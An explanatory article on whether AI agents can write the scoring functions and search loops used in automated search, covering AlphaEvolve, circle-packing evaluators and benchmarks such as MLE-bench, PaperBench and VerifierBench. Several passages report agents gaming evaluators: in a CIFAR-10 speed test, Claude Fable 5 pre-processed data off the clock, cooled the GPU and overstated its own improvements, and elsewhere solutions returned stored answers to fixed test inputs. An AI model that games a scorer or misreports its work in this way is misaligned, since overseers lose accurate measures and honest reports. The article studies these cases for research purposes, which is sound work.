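# Measuring whether AI agents can construct their own scoring functions and search loops

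## How automated search depends on a scoring function

In automated search, a computer proposes many solutions to a problem and keeps the ones that score well. Each proposed solution is a *candidate*, such as a program, a geometric layout, or a patch to existing code. The *evaluator*, or scoring function, is the program or model that takes a candidate and returns a score. An evaluator that returns only pass or fail is a *verifier*. In recent systems, a large language model proposes the candidates, and these systems have produced new mathematical constructions and faster code for data centres. In the best-known of them, a person still writes the evaluator. A series of experiments in 2025 and 2026 set out to test whether an AI agent (a language model that works through a task with tools such as a code editor and a terminal) can write an evaluator for a new objective, and then build and run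 the search that uses it.

### The search loop

A *search loop* generates candidates, scores them, keeps some and uses those to generate more. AlphaEvolve, the main example here, took its loop from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied to open problems in combinatorics in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). To use FunSearch, a person writes a function called `evaluate`, which scores a candidate, and a starting program, which can be trivial. FunSearch then shows the language model two programs from earlier rounds, ordered by score, and the header of a third for the model to write. It runs the new program, discards it if it crashes, exceeds its time limit or produces something invalid, and otherwise stores it with its score. Programs with higher scores are more likely to appear in later prompts.

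FunSearch maintains several separate populations of programs so that the search doesn't converge on one idea. It periodically wipes out the worse half of the populations and restarts each of those from a copy of a good program in a surviving population. The published results took about a million samples from the model. One result was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line (a "cap set"), larger than any previously known.

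Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described the successor. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines or so. AlphaEvolve edits whole files in any programming language and, with stronger models and fuller prompts, gets by on thousands of samples. One turn of its loop goes like this:

1. The controller draws a parent program from a database of past programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
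2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material from the user.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent, as a set of search-and-replace edits.
4. The controller applies the edits, which gives a new candidate.
5. The evaluator runs the candidate and returns one or more scores.
6. The candidate goes into the database with its scores attached, and the loop starts again.

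Only step 5 tests a proposal against anything outside the model. The search can still work when most of the model's proposals are bad, because they score badly and are discarded. It would fail if the evaluator were wrong that often.

In the overview diagram by Novikov and colleagues, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The user must provide the "what", a function that maps a solution to a set of numbers. Google kept this arrangement when it turned AlphaEvolve into a commercial service. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced the general release in July 2026 and listed two things a customer has to bring, a seed program and a deterministic evaluator. Google supplies the language models, the program database and the software that builds the prompts. Google Cloud's *Logical flow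 and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* says the customer is "responsible for designing and implementing a suitable evaluator".

The evaluator also has to run unattended. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* rules out any objective that requires a person to judge each solution. Manual judging would be impractical at the pace of these searches. At Klarna, a payments company and early customer, AlphaEvolve went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, or about one every five minutes, day and night.

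Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes add-ons, called skills, that let a coding assistant configure an experiment, run it and advise on how to implement the evaluator. The guide gives no figures on how good the resulting evaluators are.

### Kinds of evaluator and what they cost

The kind of scoring function that takes the least compute is an exact checker, which works out from the candidate alone whether it meets the rules and how good it is. For cap sets, that means testing that no three points lie in a line and then counting the points. An exact checker needs no special hardware and gives the same answer every time. Speed matters because the loop has to score every candidate. FunSearch typically ran 150 evaluators in parallel. A million candidates at 20 minutes each, roughly the slowest evaluation it could handle, would have taken them three months.

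Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, relied even more on fast scoring when they ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In their usual set-up, each candidate is a small search program that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can. It may try millions of constructions in that time, which is possible only if scoring each one takes a fraction of a millisecond.

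For objectives such as speed, memory use or accuracy, the evaluator has to run the candidate on the hardware it is meant for and measure the result. Timings are noisy, so Google Cloud recommends warm-up runs and taking the best of several timings. Novikov and colleagues timed candidates on Google's own chips and achieved an average speedup of 23% for a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini models. They kept half of the input shapes they had collected out of the search, to check that the winner worked on shapes it had not been tuned for. Where the candidate is a recipe for training a model, every measurement is a training run. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible, while Google Cloud advises keeping each evaluation to roughly ten minutes. Doing 100 compute-hours of work in ten minutes would take about 600 machines running in parallel. The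 usual way to reduce the computation is a cascade, in which every candidate takes a quick test and only the promising ones go on to the full evaluation.

Some things are too risky or too slow to measure directly. Google could not safely run thousands of untested scheduling rules in its data centres, so Novikov and colleagues scored them in a simulator that replayed historical workloads. A simulator used this way is a *proxy evaluator*, a safer or faster substitute for the real measurement. Most of the effort goes into building it and checking whether its scores match real performance. In this case they did, and measurements across the fleet after the rollout showed that the winning rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

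When an expert can tell which of two outputs is better but cannot write down a formula, a learned predictor can provide the score. Google Cloud suggests collecting the expert's choices, fitting a logistic regression to them (a simple statistical model that predicts which option the expert would pick) and using the fitted model as the score. This still requires human judgment, but earlier in the process. It takes the expert's time, and there is a risk that the search will reach outputs unlike any the expert compared.

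Finally, a language model can act as judge. AlphaEvolve supports this for qualities that are hard to define, such as the simplicity of a program. Setup takes little effort because a paragraph of grading instructions is enough. But Google Cloud advises against using a model's raw grades as the live score, saying they are slow, noisy and open to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a gap in the evaluator without achieving the goal.

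### A worked example: 26 circles in a square

A Google Cloud tutorial starts new customers on the problem of placing 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Novikov and colleagues used the same problem in 2025, when AlphaEvolve raised the best-known sum from 2.634 to just under 2.636. The goal is clear, but it leaves several decisions to whoever writes the evaluator.

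The first is which layouts are legal. Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, writes the rules out in full. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r stays inside the square if r is no larger than x, 1 − x, y or 1 − y. Two circles do not overlap if

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)².

Four wall conditions for each of the 26 circles and one condition for each of the 325 pairs make 429 inequalities. An evaluator that leaves some out can give a high score to an invalid packing. For example, if it tested only the walls, it would give a score of 13 to 26 circles of radius one half, all stacked on the same spot.

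The evaluator also has to check conditions that the English sentence leaves implicit, such as that there are 26 circles and that no radius is negative. In the tutorial, each candidate program returns its own total along with the centres and radii, so the evaluator should recompute the total from the radii. It also has to reject NaN ("not a number") values. In most programming languages, a less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a test of the form "reject if the distance is too small" will let it through.

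Setting the numerical tolerance is harder. Good packings contain many touching circles, and the best known one has 78 contacts. Where two circles touch, the distance between their centres equals the sum of their radii exactly, but a computer's rounding may make it slightly smaller. A strict test can therefore reject a good layout, while a lenient one admits small overlaps. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a paper on a related search system, records the different tolerances that teams chose. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, allows an error of 10⁻⁶. ShinkaEvolve, another such system, allows 10⁻⁷, and AlphaEvolve allows none.

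These amounts are small, but large enough to change which result holds the record. If any two circles may overlap by 10⁻⁷, every radius can grow by half of that, and the sum rises by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. ShinkaEvolve's headline result was 2.635983283, slightly higher than the best-known sum in August 2026, 2.635983085, which Agarwal checked with no tolerance. The headline result was presumably the one scored with the lenient test. *ThetaEvolve* avoids this problem by searching with the lenient test and then shrinking the radii until the layout passes the strict one. Agarwal avoids it by treating every coordinate as an exact fraction, so that nothing needs rounding.

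The last decision is whether to give near misses partial credit, and Google's advice on this conflicts. In the tutorial, an illegal layout scores minus infinity, and the evaluator returns an explanation of the fault that the model can use in its next attempt. Google Cloud likewise recommends treating correctness as a hard gate, as the main defence against candidates that game the metric. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, because a search that receives only "fail" has no information about which failures came close.

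Georgiev and colleagues wanted to find cylinders that all touch one another. They could have counted the touching cylinders and given illegal arrangements a score of minus infinity, but they found that a continuous score based on the distances made the search faster and more successful. However, a soft penalty has to be large enough to outweigh what breaking the rule adds to the score. For example, suppose every radius in the best-known packing of 26 circles grows by a tiny amount e. The sum of the radii rises by 26e, and the total overlap rises by at most 156e, or 2e at each of the 78 contacts. If the evaluator subtracts less than a sixth of the total overlap, the overlapping packing scores higher than the original.

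Writing the evaluator doesn't require knowing the best possible score, because the evaluator only has to compare layouts correctly. Agarwal proved that no layout can exceed 2.717, about 3% above the record, but the true maximum is still unknown.

### Why writing the evaluator is a separate ability

An agent that packs circles well may still write a bad evaluator for circle packings. Solving the problem takes only one valid answer, found by any method, but an evaluator must accept every valid candidate, including kinds its author didn't anticipate, and reject every invalid one.

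Suppose the evaluator's author starts from the tutorial's seed program, which arranges the circles in concentric rings, and saves time by checking each circle for overlap only with its neighbours in the rings. This shortcut may well work on the seed and other ring layouts, but it fails once the search moves to layouts without rings, and the best-known packing has no symmetry. Testing the evaluator on the author's own solutions would not reveal the problem, because those solutions rest on the same assumptions about the task as the shortcut.

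The search loop makes both kinds of error worse. When an evaluator wrongly rejects a family of valid candidates, the search abandons that family and nobody sees what it missed. A wrongly accepted candidate with a high score does more visible damage, because it enters the database and appears in later prompts as an example to improve on, which leads to more candidates like it. The evaluator must also rank valid candidates in a way that guides the search towards better ones. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier a critical component. In some of their runs, a poor choice drew the search towards trivial solutions they wanted to avoid.

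If this is right, the need to write evaluators limits how far search can run without people. An agent could propose excellent solutions and still need a person to write the evaluator for each new objective. Practitioners' accounts support this, though they are anecdotal. One practitioner argued in InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) that the published successes come mostly from well-designed environments for the model and the search, although the model gets the attention.

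### Where the check is short

For many mathematical problems, the evaluator is easy to write. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose their problems because they were "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve". Novikov and colleagues write that for mathematics the scoring function is "typically very simple". In a search for a large graph with some property, for example, the function generates the graph, checks the property and returns the size. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. An agent that can write a competitive search heuristic can presumably also write a short function that checks a graph, and if it can't, a person could write one in a few hours.

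I find this mostly convincing for mathematics, with a reservation about what "short" means.

A short check can still be hard to get right. The kissing number problem asks how many spheres of equal size can touch a central one without overlapping. Testing an arrangement directly runs into the same rounding trouble as with the circles. Novikov and colleagues avoided this with a lemma, which states that a set of points yields a valid arrangement if it excludes the origin and no two points are closer together than the farthest point is from the origin. With whole-number coordinates, a computer can test that condition exactly. AlphaEvolve found 593 such points in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The test takes only a few lines of code, but writing it required knowing the lemma. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve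 made its discoveries and advised on how to formulate them, so the few hours of preparation sometimes required specialists.

The need for a scoring function restricts automated search much more outside mathematics and code optimisation. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, and they cite the natural sciences, where researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments. A commenter in InfoQ raised the same concern about ordinary business software, which often has no agreed criterion of success. Google Cloud tells customers who have no automatic way to score solutions that their core task is to build a surrogate or simulation that can.

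*Materials science in the era of large language models*, a review article, describes a system called Eureka. It used a language model to write reward functions, which are the scoring functions used to train simulated robots. These outperformed expert-written reward functions on a large majority of tasks. But Eureka could identify its better reward functions only because the simulations separately measured results such as how long a robot stayed upright. An agent with a new objective may have no such measure for comparing the scoring functions it writes.

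## What existing research benchmarks supply to the agent

To test whether an agent can write a scoring function, designers must first decide what to withhold. An agent given a finished scoring function has no reason to write another, so its result mostly reflects how well it searches. Most benchmarks of AI research ability supply the function, or at least the formula behind it, because their designers wanted to measure something else.

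### Four cases

A tester could set the 26-circle problem in four ways, each of which leaves more to the agent:

- *Callable scorer.* The agent receives the evaluator as a program and can run it on any layout. AlphaEvolve works this way.
- *Stated metric.* The agent reads that the score is the sum of the radii and that circles may not overlap or leave the square, but the tester keeps the program that computes it. The agent can write its own copy and has to guess details such as the numerical tolerance.
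- *Stated goal.* The agent reads only that the circles should be as large as possible, and has to work out what that means. It could maximise the sum of the radii, the total area or the radius of the smallest circle. Total area favours one huge circle with small ones in the gaps, while the smallest radius favours 26 equal circles.
- *Open goal.* The agent learns only that the subject is circle packing, and chooses the problem as well.

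Withholding more from the agent also makes the result harder to grade. When the agent has only a metric or a goal, the tester can keep a *reference evaluator*, a trusted evaluator that the agent never sees, and compare the agent's evaluator with it. For a stated goal, that comparison is fair only if the wording makes clear which evaluator is right. If the instructions asked only for large circles, an agent that maximises total area has made no mistake. With an open goal, the tester can't prepare a reference evaluator. InnovationEval and shadow evaluations have the same difficulty in judging open-ended research.

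A tester can decide separately whether to give the agent an evaluator and whether to give it a search loop. The Meta-Agent Challenge and Evo-Bench test whether an agent can run the search itself.

### Benchmarks with a callable scorer

RE-Bench, which the nonprofit evaluator METR published in 2024, consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that on most of these problems, agents receive a scoring function that shows them exactly how well they are doing. In the original RE-Bench results, the agents, which are now two years old, did better than human experts when time was short but worse when both had more time.

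Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) reduces the same arrangement to three files. The first holds the data preparation and the evaluation, which the agent may not change. The second contains a small language model and its training procedure, which the agent edits. The third is a page of instructions written by a person. The agent changes the training code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the score improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. It runs about 100 experiments a night. In one run of about two days, an agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11%.

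The score in autoresearch is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of unseen text. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the more common measure, loss per token, changes with the size of the token vocabulary even if the model predicts the text no better. Measuring per byte removes this effect, so different model designs can be compared fairly. Choosing this measure took some knowledge, but the agent doesn't have to make the choice because autoresearch supplies the score.

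The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset in the shortest time, using eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but said they looked much like other recent records by humans. It added that nobody had disclosed how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the agents.

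Researchers can measure agents against the speedrun because it has a long public history. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) started agents from one record and gave them a description of the next, but agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini still struggled to match the speedup. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, the company Intology tested autoresearch and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, which recovered 9.3% of the progress humans had made. The agents used most of their computation to tune hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate) and rarely tried a new algorithm.

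Agents have done better on a narrower version of the problem. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code could change little besides the optimizer, the part of the training code that updates the model. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 training steps, against a human record of 2,990. The 2% gain took about 14,000 GPU-hours. The result shows that an agent can search for weeks and set a record when someone else has defined how results are scored.

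In a 2026 speed test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, agents had a scorer they could call and had to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5 began training on shrunken images and switched to full-size ones later, which helped bring its best run down to 1.83 seconds, 7.6% below the record.

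The scoring tool measured a gain of about 22% for Fable. Much of the difference between that figure and the real gain came from reward hacking. Fable prepared training data before the clock started, resubmitted equivalent code hoping to get a faster machine, and paused for a minute to let the GPU cool. To find the real gain, the testers had to audit the solutions, count the preparation time and repeat the measurement 200 times.

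### MLE-bench and its hidden grader

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent receives the data and the competition's description, which names the metric. It can send its predictions to a server that checks whether the file is valid but doesn't return a score. The original competitors had more feedback, since they could often get a score up to five times a day.

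In 2024, the best agent won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, an *agent harness*, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. A more recent online digest, *Agentic & self-improvement advances*, lists ML-Master 2.0 at 56.44%, presumably on the same measure.

AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle competitions, contains a search loop that repeatedly prompts the model to improve on earlier solutions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose harnesses. Part of the score with AIDE therefore comes from the loop its developers wrote rather than from the model.

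### PaperBench and its hidden rubric

PaperBench comes closest to supplying only a stated goal. The agent receives a machine-learning paper and a list of clarifications, and has to infer which results matter and replicate them from scratch. Starace and colleagues grade the attempt with a rubric that the agent never sees, a weighted tree of pass-or-fail requirements. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements. A paper is an unusually detailed goal, however, and it includes numbers the agent can compare its results against.

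The best agent in the main experiment of April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work (best of three attempts), while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. These scores date from early 2025 and don't show how current models perform.

The work that went into the rubrics is more relevant to evaluator writing. Each rubric took several weeks to write with one of the paper's original authors, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write them well enough. They also had to test the language model that applied the rubrics, which agreed with human grades on about 83% of the requirements across five papers. People therefore wrote the evaluator, the most laborious part of building PaperBench, and the agents submit only a replication. If an agent misjudges which results matter,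 its score falls just as it would after a coding error, so the two can't be distinguished from the total score.

None of these benchmarks lets the agent choose its goal.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the metric | Can the agent call it? | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | The benchmark's authors | Yes, on most tasks | Skill at improving code and models against a known measure |
| autoresearch | Karpathy | Yes, after each five-minute training run | Skill at finding changes that lower a given loss |
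| NanoGPT-Bench | The speedrun's organisers | Yes, by training the model and measuring its loss | Ability to repeat human progress in training speed |
| CIFAR-10 speed test | The testers | Yes, through a scoring tool | Faster training, once people have removed the reward hacking |
| MLE-bench | Kaggle's organisers, with grading code by OpenAI | No, only a validity check | Skill at building predictive models without an official score |
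| PaperBench | OpenAI researchers and the papers' authors | No | Ability to reimplement a paper and find its main results |

### Strong optimisers, few new methods

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what agents produce when the metric comes with the task. They ran seven models on 36 tasks, three times each. The tasks included speeding up programs, writing GPU code and improving small models. Each task gives the agent a working but deliberately poor program and between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. An automatic evaluator then scores the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting program and an expert's solution.

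The agents were good at this. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.739 and the weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.502. Much of that gap came from inconsistency between runs, since it shrank from 0.237 to 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted only the best of each model's three runs. All seven models usually turned their ideas into code that ran correctly, but they differed more in how close their final submissions came to the best score they had reached during the run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final submissions averaged only 80% of that best score, while five of the other models kept about 96% or more.

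Li and colleagues took the best run for each model on each task, 252 solutions in total, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them by type. Only three solutions counted as novel after a manual check. In 111, the agent had combined several established optimisations. Sixteen exploited the evaluator, for instance by working out its fixed test inputs and returning stored answers.

The count of three is probably too low, because the manual check covered only solutions that Opus had already labelled novel, so it could remove solutions from the count but not add any. The evaluator also gave no credit for novelty, so the agents had little reason to risk an untested idea when a familiar one would score. They might invent more under other instructions. The runs ended on July 10, 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

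In another experiment, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise a weaker model's harness over four rounds, using the weaker model's results on three tasks. The revisions converged on advice to identify what the evaluator rewards, to try a larger change when progress stalls, and to protect the best version so far. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on similar ones, with no clear gain on other kinds of task. This suggests that studying a supplied evaluator helps an agent score higher, but an agent can do that without being able to write an evaluator.

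### Why a high score says little about writing evaluators

Benchmarks like autoresearch give every agent the same scoring function, so differences between agents' scores can't come from differences in their ability to write one. A stronger model will probably be better at both searching and writing evaluators, but these scores can't establish how closely the two abilities are correlated.

The supplied metrics also contain a good deal of expert judgment. One task used by Li and colleagues is to train a model to solve visual maths problems, scored on 100 held-out questions. The evaluator returns zero if the model's accuracy on general questions about images drops by more than 10%. This rule reflects the knowledge that narrow training can damage a model's other skills, which a maths score alone would miss. Karpathy's choice of bits per byte and the weights in the PaperBench rubrics also depend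 on expert judgment. Because these decisions are already made for the agent, doing well on the tasks doesn't show whether it could make them itself.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge this gap in MLE-bench. They write that Kaggle competitions come with clean data and clear metrics, whereas in real AI research "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem". METR (2026) raised a related doubt in a discussion of how to measure AI's effect on research, suggesting that agents could find good solutions to textbook or toy problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms at leading AI companies.

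Reward hacking is limited evidence that agents understand evaluators well enough to write one. An agent that cools the GPU before a timed run has found something the evaluator fails to control for. In its working notes, Fable used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and the low-level code, not for the cooling pauses or the hunt for fast machines. That suggests it could have named some of the rules a better evaluator needed. But it found these gaps by working against an existing evaluator for a long time, while whoever writes a new one has to anticipate them before any candidate has exposed them. Fable was also an unreliable judge of its own results. In one final report, it listed features of the program it had started from among its own improvements.

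### Local tests and validation splits

A defender of these benchmarks could reply that agents routinely write evaluators while working on them. In MLE-bench, the server returns no score, so the agent has to set aside part of the training data as a validation split, compute the metric on it, and use the result to choose between its models. Mistakes in this process can lose the agent medals. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition, its medal count rose overall but sometimes fell from one hour to the next. They attribute the drops to AIDE's imperfect selection of its best attempt so far, which had replaced a better solution with a worse one.

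DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran into a similar problem in the tests by Li and colleagues. Its task was to choose up to 5,000 training examples, from a pool of 50,000, that would make a small model better at following instructions. To save time, it judged its early attempts on 50 prompts. One of them scored 0.52, against 0.48 for the untrained baseline, a lead of two prompts. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n prompts is

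√(p(1 − p)/n),

which for a rate near one half is about 0.07 with 50 prompts. The lead was well within the noise, and by the agent's own account it spent about eight rounds chasing it. It then switched to the full set of 541 prompts, which cut the standard error to 0.021, and found that all the training it had tried made the model worse. Along the way it also noticed that the local scoring script was returning stored results from earlier rounds, and fixed it.

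The reply is partly right, because this is real work on an evaluator, but it is the easier part of the job. The Kaggle agent has the formula and labelled data that the test data can be expected to resemble. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a working script and a fixed set of prompts. Both had to estimate a quantity that someone else had defined, which takes statistical care. They did not have to decide which candidates are valid or what makes one better than another, as an agent with a new objective must.

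The final score also doesn't show how well the agent did even this part. DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted only eight examples, which left the model about as good as it had been at the start. The official evaluator gave the submission 0.932 out of 1, even though the agent had trusted a misleading test for most of the run. An agent can also measure its attempts carefully and still score poorly because it has no good ideas.

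Researchers could score this hidden work by saving each agent's local evaluator and running it on candidates whose official scores they already know. Li and colleagues collected some of the records this would need. They had every agent keep a journal of its measurements and officially scored the intermediate versions, so they could check how well the agents' own numbers predicted the official ones. In VerifierBench, the agent submits the checker itself.

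## Testing pass-or-fail checkers against hidden cases

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, gave 19 language models 222 tasks and had them write a verifier for each task instead of solving it. They ran every verifier on candidates that the model had never seen and whose correct verdicts they already knew. This is a good template for testing how well models write evaluators, because the score depends only on the evaluator's verdicts.

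The agent gets the same instruction and working environment it would get for solving the task, such as a code repository or a simulated bank. It also learns what format the candidates will be in. It doesn't get the reference solution, the source benchmark's verifier or any hidden test cases. It has 90 minutes to write one program that returns PASS or FAIL for any candidate.

While writing its verifier, the agent can run *self-tests*, in which it makes up candidates and checks that the draft accepts the ones it believes are right and rejects the ones it believes are wrong. It has no other evidence of how the verifier will behave.

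In the circle-packing example, the testers told the agent its goal but withheld a reference evaluator. They had to check that evaluator before they could use it to grade agents.

### Tasks and hidden cases

The tasks come from six existing benchmarks for agents. In 95 of them, taken from BFCL and ACEBench, a candidate is a set of function calls, and the verifier must check whether the functions and their arguments match the request. In another 80, a candidate is an agent's work in a simulated world, such as the customer-service desks of τ²-bench or the everyday apps of AppWorld. The verdict in these tasks can depend on which steps the agent took and what it left in the database. The last 47 come from SWE-bench Verified, where a candidate is a patch for a real bug in an open-source project such as Django.

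For these tasks, Yin and colleagues built 4,993 hidden test cases, an average of about seven valid and fifteen invalid candidates per task.

| Group | Correct verdict | Cases | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | PASS | 222 | The designated solution, one per task |
| Valid variants | PASS | 1,344 | The solution in another format (840), or another permitted way of doing the task (504) |
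| Ordinary errors | FAIL | 2,629 | Unfinished, incomplete or slightly wrong solutions, and solutions that break something else |
| Attacks | FAIL | 798 | Candidates built to get a PASS without doing the task properly |

The valid variants are meant to catch a common shortcut, in which an agent solves the task once, stores its answer and has the verifier compare every candidate with it. That verifier might accept the reference solution, but it would reject candidates that reach the goal by another permitted route.

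### Auditing the answer key

Each source benchmark has its own verifier, and Yin and colleagues wanted to use these as reference evaluators. But published verifiers contain bugs, and a hidden case can also have the wrong label. They therefore put both through an audit of six checks:

1. *Replay.* They run the source verifier on every case and compare its verdict with the label they gave the case when they built it.
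2. *Repeatability.* They run it again from the same starting state. The verdict must not change.
3. *Provenance.* They link every recorded verdict to the exact case and verifier version that produced it.
4. *Consistency.* Two cases that look identical to the verifier must not have opposite labels.
5. *Trivial baselines.* The cases for each task must expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
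6. *Mutation testing.* They alter one check in the source verifier, for instance by removing it. At least one case must then get a different verdict.

Mutation testing shows whether the hidden cases test the rules in the answer key. If a bank task requires a refund of the right amount, but removing the amount check changes no verdict, the cases can't distinguish a verifier that checks the amount from one that doesn't. Yin and colleagues tried 1,410 alterations, and the final set of cases detected all of them. Where a label and a source verifier disagreed, they went back to the task's requirements to decide which was wrong.

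The audit removed 45 of the 267 initial tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 35 of those, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passed, so a candidate could pass even if some tests never ran. Another Terminal-Bench verifier counted a web page as safe when the browser failed to start, and the last one gave opposite verdicts on the same candidate. The other eight were five BFCL tasks whose answer keys contradicted the rules on default arguments and three SWE-bench tasks whose faulty result parsing could pass a candidate that changed nothing.

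VerifierBench is probably easier without Terminal-Bench. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with VerifierBench, tested generated verifiers on 33 tasks from a newer release, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Verifiers written by the model GLM-5.2 in a harness called Pi accepted 39% of the reference solutions, compared with 69% in VerifierBench for the same model and harness.

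### Normalized balanced accuracy

About 69% of the hidden cases are invalid, so a verifier that rejects everything would be right 69% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Yin and colleagues measure the two kinds of case separately. The true positive rate is the share of valid cases that get a PASS, and the true negative rate is the share of invalid cases that get a FAIL. They work out both for each task and average them over all the tasks. The score, called *normalized balanced accuracy*, is

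true positive rate + true negative rate − 100,

with both rates in percent.

For GPT-6 Astra, the top model, the rates are 67.4 and 94.6, which gives 67.4 + 94.6 − 100 = 62.0. The published score is 62.1, and the difference comes from rounding the rates. A verifier that rejects everything gets 0 + 100 − 100 = 0, and one that accepts everything gets 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. Random guessing also averages 0, and perfect agreement with the reference evaluator gives 100.

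The score measures how much better a verifier does than one that ignores the candidate, so GPT-6 Astra's score is not the 84% of all cases its verifiers judged correctly. A verifier that crashes or runs out of time is marked wrong on that case whatever the correct answer was, so a score can fall below zero.

### Results for 19 models

Yin and colleagues ran all 19 models in the Pi harness, where scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 54.0 and Kimi K3 third with 53.4. Scores also depend on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, compared with 54.0 in Pi.

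All the models were better at rejecting invalid candidates than at accepting valid ones. True negative rates ranged from 79.2% to 96.3%, and true positive rates from 21.1% to 70.2%. Even Kimi K3, which had the highest true positive rate, failed to accept about three in ten valid solutions. Crashes and timeouts explain only part of this, because between 57% and 100% of the valid candidates that didn't get a PASS, depending on the model, got an explicit FAIL.

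The averages hide a large difference between kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Valid accepted, mean of 19 models | Invalid rejected, mean of 19 models | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Simulated worlds | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code patches | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

On function-call tasks, eight of the models accepted valid candidates more reliably than they rejected invalid ones. For these tasks, the verifier can compare a few arguments with a written definition. In a simulated world, it has to determine which action sequences and final states are permitted, and every model accepted fewer than half of the valid candidates on those tasks.

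Resistance to attacks is weak evidence by itself that a verifier works, because a verifier that rejects everything also resists every attack. In the simulated worlds, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks, but they also accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

### Verifiers that reject everything

Most false rejections come from verifiers that return FAIL on every hidden case for their task. In the task-by-task records that Yin and colleagues had for nine of the models, these verifiers produced between 88% and 96% of each model's false rejections.

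In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra verifiers, made under four combinations of harness and reasoning effort, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers in each combination rejected everything. With the Pi harness at low effort, the 75 verifiers that rejected everything made 551 false rejections, while the other 147 made 36 in total. Only 23 verifiers accepted some of the valid candidates for their task and rejected others.

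This all-or-nothing pattern arises because a verifier typically requires a candidate to pass a series of checks, so one faulty check is enough to fail a valid candidate. Many of a task's valid candidates are the reference solution in a different format, so a check that wrongly rejects something in the reference solution will usually reject them too. The invalid candidates also fail, and count as correct rejections. The pattern is therefore partly a result of how the test was built. With more independent solutions to each task, more of these verifiers might accept at least one.

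These verifiers also account for the apparent strength in rejecting invalid candidates. Each one adds a true positive rate of 0% and a true negative rate of 100% to the averages. In the low-effort Pi condition, the overall rates were 64.0% and 95.0%. Without the 75 verifiers that rejected everything, they become

64.0 × 222 / 147 ≈ 96.7% of valid candidates accepted, and

(95.0 × 222 − 100 × 75) / 147 ≈ 92.4% of invalid candidates rejected.

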